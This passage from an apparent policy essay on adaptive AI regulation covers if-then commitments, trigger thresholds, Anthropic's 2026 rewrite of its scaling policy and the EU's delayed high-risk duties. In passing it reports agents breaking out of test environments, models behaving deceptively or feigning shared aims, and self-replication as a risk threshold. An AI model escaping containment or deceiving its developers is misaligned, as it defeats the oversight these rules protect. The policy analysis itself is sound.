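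The model should also include the regulator's mistakes. Fisheries scientists simulate the fish, the surveys that miscount them, and the rule that sets next year's catch from the faulty count. *Uncertainty in management strategy evaluation (MSE)* (Gaichas, 2020) presents such an exercise for New England herring alongside Robust Decision Making. These simulations are closer to testing a regulation than reservoir planning is. A simulation of AI approval could likewise include an agency that sometimes approves dangerous models and blocks safe ones.

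Money is also too narrow a measure, because a single total would hide disagreements between people with different priorities. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) describes an exercise about a lakeside town whose residents hold three worldviews, each with its own ideas of how the world works and what matters. The analysts found good plans for each worldview, measured how much each plan would disappoint people with the other two, and searched for a compromise. An AI regulator could do the same for people who care most about preventing mass deaths, spreading useful products, or limiting the power of governments and companies.

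### Can it work without a trusted model?

The most serious objection is that nobody has a well-tested model of how developers and attackers would respond to an approval law. Water and climate planners start with physical models that scientists have checked against measurements for decades. The Colorado River states could argue about the cuts partly because they accepted the bureau's account of how water moves through the reservoirs. If the relationships assumed in a model are wrong, running it 20,000 times repeats the error.

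The contrast is weaker than it appears. In the climate study, the largest regrets came from assumptions about economic damage, population and growth, not from the physics of warming. The terrorism insurance analysis that Congress used in 2007 had no physical model of terrorists or of a future Congress. Lempert also describes a test of Sacramento's 2016 transport plan that used a simple model fitted to the regional agency's model. Whether the plan met its 2035 goals depended mainly on cars' fuel efficiency and on how much people changed their driving in response to the cost of driving and to economic growth.

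Robust planners can also use structured expert judgement where measurements are missing. In one common procedure, experts give estimates and reasons privately, see one another's answers, discuss them and then estimate again. Another gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Climate planners rely on such methods. Nobody can yet model the collapse of the polar ice sheets with confidence, so in 2019 researchers published estimates of future sea level that drew on the structured judgements of 22 specialists.

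Robust planning requires less from these experts than expected-value analysis does. If half of them think tests would catch 30 percent of dangerous models and the other half say 90, analysts can try both figures without deciding who is right. But when the ranges are wide, often no rule works in every future. Approval fails in 10 of the 16 futures above, so the analysis would not give a legislator a clear verdict.

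Expert judgement is a weaker substitute for the relationships themselves. Experts on ice can draw on glaciers that have already retreated, but no expert has seen an approval law for frontier AI in operation. Mengesha and colleagues admit that where governments have never acted, ratings of what would work are "informed guesses". If every expert forgets that developers might move their testing abroad, averaging their answers will not correct the omission. Analysts could reduce this risk by asking rival groups, including one that opposes the rule, to build separate models, and then checking whether the same assumptions decide the result in each.

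The objection therefore holds against using such a model to choose the best AI law. It is much weaker against using one to find out what a law depends on, because legislators already rely on unstated models that nobody can check. A containment standard for AI test environments would be a sensible place to start. Developers already have records of how often their agents broke out, and researchers can rerun those cases with and without a proposed safeguard, so they would rely less on expert judgement.

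## Will adaptive rules change when they should?

A containment standard written for the agents of 2026 may not contain those of 2028, so someone will have to update it in time. The rival camps largely agree on how to prepare for this. Academics writing in Science recommended if-then protocols, robust planners build signposts and triggers into their plans, and AI developers have published if-then commitments since 2023. Transformer noted in 2024 that the academics' proposal closely resembled what the developers were already doing.

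Two events in 2026 tested this idea. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, and in July the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems.

### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave the full version of the example mentioned earlier, a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment has four parts:

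- **A threshold.** With the model's advice, a malicious person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage.
- **A measurement.** Ideally, testers would watch novices try to build the weapon, which is obviously out of the question. They can have novices practise similar laboratory steps on a harmless organism, or simply ask the model questions about biology.
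- **A prepared action.** The developer keeps determined users from getting the advice, and stores the model where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If it can't do both, it neither releases nor keeps such a model until it can.
- **A responsible body.** Under a voluntary commitment this is the developer. A regulator could also enforce the commitment.

The quick tests are deliberately easier than building a weapon. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends that developers leave a buffer and act when tests suggest a model is getting close to the threshold.

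### What a trigger needs

The signpost must be observable, but nobody can directly measure whether a model could replace an expert adviser, so testers have to infer it from other evidence.

The signpost also has to move early enough. If capability grows at a steady rate, the trigger should sit at:

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−(time to measure + time to act) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, and horizons double every four months. If testing takes three months and building safeguards takes another six, the trigger should be about 21 hours. METR's horizon estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a cautious regulator would set the trigger at about 9 hours. If the estimates proved accurate, the safeguards would be ready about five months early, so developers would have some reason to complain.

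Someone independent of the developer should monitor the signpost, because a developer that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold is also deciding whether to delay its own product. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

Finally, the prepared action must still be in the interest of whoever has to take it, unless someone else can force them to act. The seaside town's future council, for example, may prefer a new hospital to the storm barrier its predecessors planned.

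### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose 10 of the next 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 9 of them but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It will raise 28 alarms, of which 19 are false. After a few pointless delays, officials will face pressure to make the test less sensitive. Suppose the adjusted test flags only 2 percent of safe models but catches only 6 of the dangerous ones. False alarms will fall from 19 to about 4, but the number of dangerous models missed will rise from 1 to 4.

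Mengesha points out that missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. They can also reassure people who would otherwise have kept looking. Anthropic's earliest break-in of 2026 went unnoticed from January to August, so a trigger based on known break-ins would have undercounted by one during those months.

Some people think AI models have already met the conditions that should trigger a pause. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developer's aims. Models have since done all of these things, or come close, and development has not paused. The argument has some force, but a trigger written in 2020 could have been a bad one. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided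 that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and changed the trigger into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing.

That may have been honest learning, but a company trying to avoid an inconvenient rule would do the same thing, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. It would be easier if developers had to explain any change to a trigger before testing the next model against it.

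### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development or release if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause, though it kept its existing safeguards.

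In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic quoted a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

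Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mention another justification for the change. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a ruinous pause. They also note that Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewrite.

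The critics mostly accept that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but they object that people had relied on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that breaking the promise will make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objection there was that a commitment a company can change whenever it likes is not really a commitment. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, found the change understandable but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a long series of small rationalisations leads the company somewhere it would once have condemned.

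Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would abandon under pressure. They also welcomed Anthropic's new public risk reports, although these rely largely on what the company says about itself.

The old policy did contain a signpost for relaxing its requirements. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic did not invoke this clause. The new policy says the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. The company therefore acted on a forecast, although the old policy required it to wait for an event.

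An unplanned change is not always a failure, because adaptive pathways also allow for a full reassessment. Anthropic had good evidence that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. But in May 2025 the company faced the same ambiguity over a new model and the threshold for biological weapons, and it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. That month it also made the requirement easier to meet by deciding that its security need not stop sophisticated insiders. The safeguards came at what Anthropic calls a reasonable cost, whereas a pause might have lost the company its place in the industry. That difference explains Anthropic's behaviour at least as well as the quality of the evidence does.

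The rewritten policy also makes conditional commitments. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with an extremely capable model, it will delay its work as needed to make the risk acceptable. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold. A developer can test its own model, but it knows much less about a rival's unreleased one. Anthropic can also rewrite these commitments with its board's approval, and it lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

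### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk stayed in place.

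The main reason was practical. Companies would normally show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for writing them, and many member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the duties. The European Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on business while European leaders were worried about competitiveness.

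A missing standard is an excellent signpost because anyone can check whether the standard exists. The AI Act already allowed the Commission to write its own technical specifications if the standards bodies were late, but the EU chose to move the date instead.

The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, was closer to an adaptive rule. The duties would have started a fixed number of months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or at a final deadline if that came first. The European Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates. Companies can now plan for known dates, but the duties will start then whether or not the standards are ready.

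Neither change followed a signpost set in advance. The European delay responded to a visible event, but the law had prescribed a different response. Both changes loosened a rule shortly before it would have become expensive. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, and governments can also tighten rules without a trigger, as Newsom proposed to do after the Hugging Face attack. But the two cases suggest that a written trigger offers little protection when the people bound by it can change it themselves or persuade the legislature to.

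### Filing plans before a crisis

Mengesha wants to make such changes more visible. Under the Scenario Response Registry, the public list of response plans described earlier, a public authority would keep a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Plans would be dated and follow a standard format, so that others could compare them and notice if two organisations were each relying on the other to act first. The scenarios could be public, while the plans might go only to the organisations involved. Organisations with good plans could receive lighter supervision, access to publicly funded computing power or a better chance at government contracts.

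Mengesha gives mostly economic reasons why nobody has built this already. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits, including its rivals. Companies also benefit from vague plans, which leave them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Monitoring is expensive to maintain, and without steady funding, a live indicator becomes an occasional check that no longer provides a warning.

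The registry could fail in similar ways. Companies might file impressive plans that they could not carry out, or lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. Officials might treat a full set of plans as proof that the country was prepared. Mengesha would start small anyway, with a few scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular exercises. The exercises would quickly expose some of the plans that could not be carried out. For example, if a cloud provider has promised to shut down a runaway model within an hour, an exercise could include a call at three in the morning to check whether anyone answers.

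It is less clear that the registry would have held Anthropic to its commitment to pause. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before any trigger had clearly been met, so it would not have lost the bond that Mengesha proposes. To prevent this, the registry would also have to charge companies for withdrawing a plan, or require a long notice period. Either would make companies more reluctant to file a demanding plan.

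### How a law can update itself

Legislators can keep a law current by requiring regular reviews, letting an agency change technical details, or setting an expiry date so that they have to vote to renew it. California and the EU mostly use the first two, but divide the work differently.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
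| Who can change it | The legislature | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| Can officials add a model below it? | No | Yes, if its capabilities or reach justify it |
| Scheduled review | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, from January 2027 | Full review of the Act by August 2029, then every four years |

The Commission can act much faster. If developers found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the Commission could add that model to the list, perhaps after a warning from its scientific panel, and lower the threshold later. California's department could only recommend a new definition and wait for legislators to pass it. Its yearly review is also narrow. The review includes which models and developers the law covers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which let the Hugging Face attack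 go unreported. Newsom had to order a separate review of that definition.

If rules change quickly, a developer may plan a training run for a year and then learn that its model now falls under the law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between specific rules and broad principles. Specific rules make clear what developers must do and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better, but they leave developers less certain and cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles under close supervision and adding detail as regulators learn. That advice assumes developers can live with some uncertainty, which is more plausible for a company with $20 billion in revenue than for one just over the $500 million line. It also requires officials who can judge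 whether a company's practices are good enough, and Schuett and colleagues want governments to hire them urgently.

An American agency might find it harder than the Commission to update a law. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wants the Commerce Department to adjust a threshold, it should say so plainly in the law.

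Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule, but legislators can miss the deadline. The federal guarantee for terrorism insurance lapsed for nearly two weeks after Congress failed to renew it by the end of 2014. Nothing terrible happened, but a similar lapse in a rule against releasing dangerous models might do more harm, since a developer would need only a day to publish a model's weights.

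Stanley (2025), in *Astrolabes for the Anthropocene*, suggests that a law could require officials to repeat their analysis at regular intervals or after a specified event, as environmental laws often do. But triggers that fix an action in advance raise a legal problem, because they may create law that takes effect without anyone deciding that it should, or constrain officials whose job is to use their judgement. Sarma and colleagues also advised against automatic trip wires.

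A law can avoid much of this by attaching a deadline to the trigger instead of an automatic penalty. Suppose an independent tester reports that a model is close to having a dangerous biological ability. The agency would have 30 days either to impose the prepared limit or to publish its reasons for not doing so, and the developer could not release the model in the meantime. Officials would keep their discretion but could no longer let the warning pass by doing nothing.

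### Which mistakes can be undone?

An adaptive rule corrects mistakes after they appear, so it works only for mistakes that people can correct.

| Mistake | Can people undo it? | What they cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary reporting duty | Yes, by repealing it | The staff time already spent |
| An unnecessary delay to a release | Yes, by allowing the release | What users lost while they waited |
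| A lead lost to a rival | Sometimes | Whatever the rival did with its lead |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | No | Control over every copy |
| A catastrophe | No | Lives |

Model weights are the clearest case, because publishing them cannot be undone. A government can allow the release of a withheld model later, but once the weights are public it can only strengthen its defences. When officials are unsure about a model's most dangerous abilities, this is a good reason to make developers test before they publish the weights. Karnofsky points out that thieves could strip a model's safeguards just as users of published weights can, so a dangerous model can escape control even if its developer never releases it.

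The reason for withholding a model is weaker if someone else will soon publish a similar one, because withholding it then gives defenders only a few extra months.

Officials can rely on adaptation if they have enough time to measure, decide and act between the first clear signal and serious harm, and if society can repair the damage done in the meantime. Rising fraud probably meets both conditions. An AI-assisted epidemic that starts without warning meets neither. The trigger never fires, as in the fifth future added to the example of Rules A to D. The economists' adaptive speed limit has the same weakness if the first bad news is the disaster. Any protection against such a disaster has to be in place beforehand.

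Delay can still do permanent harm. Developers can make up for lost time, but patients may die waiting for a medicine. Officials therefore have to consider how large the losses are as well as whether they are permanent. A hundred deaths from a late medicine are as permanent as a hundred deaths from an attack, though a pandemic could kill millions.

A lost lead is the hardest entry in the table to judge, and Anthropic's case for dropping its pause depends on it. AI companies have overtaken one another many times, so a company that falls six months behind may well catch up. In RAND's model of two countries racing to build AI, falling behind becomes permanent only when one of them reaches the final breakthrough. Nobody knows whether the real race has a final breakthrough, or how close it is. A law that made every developer in a country pause at the same threshold would remove much of a company's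 fear of losing to domestic rivals, but not its fear of losing to foreign ones.
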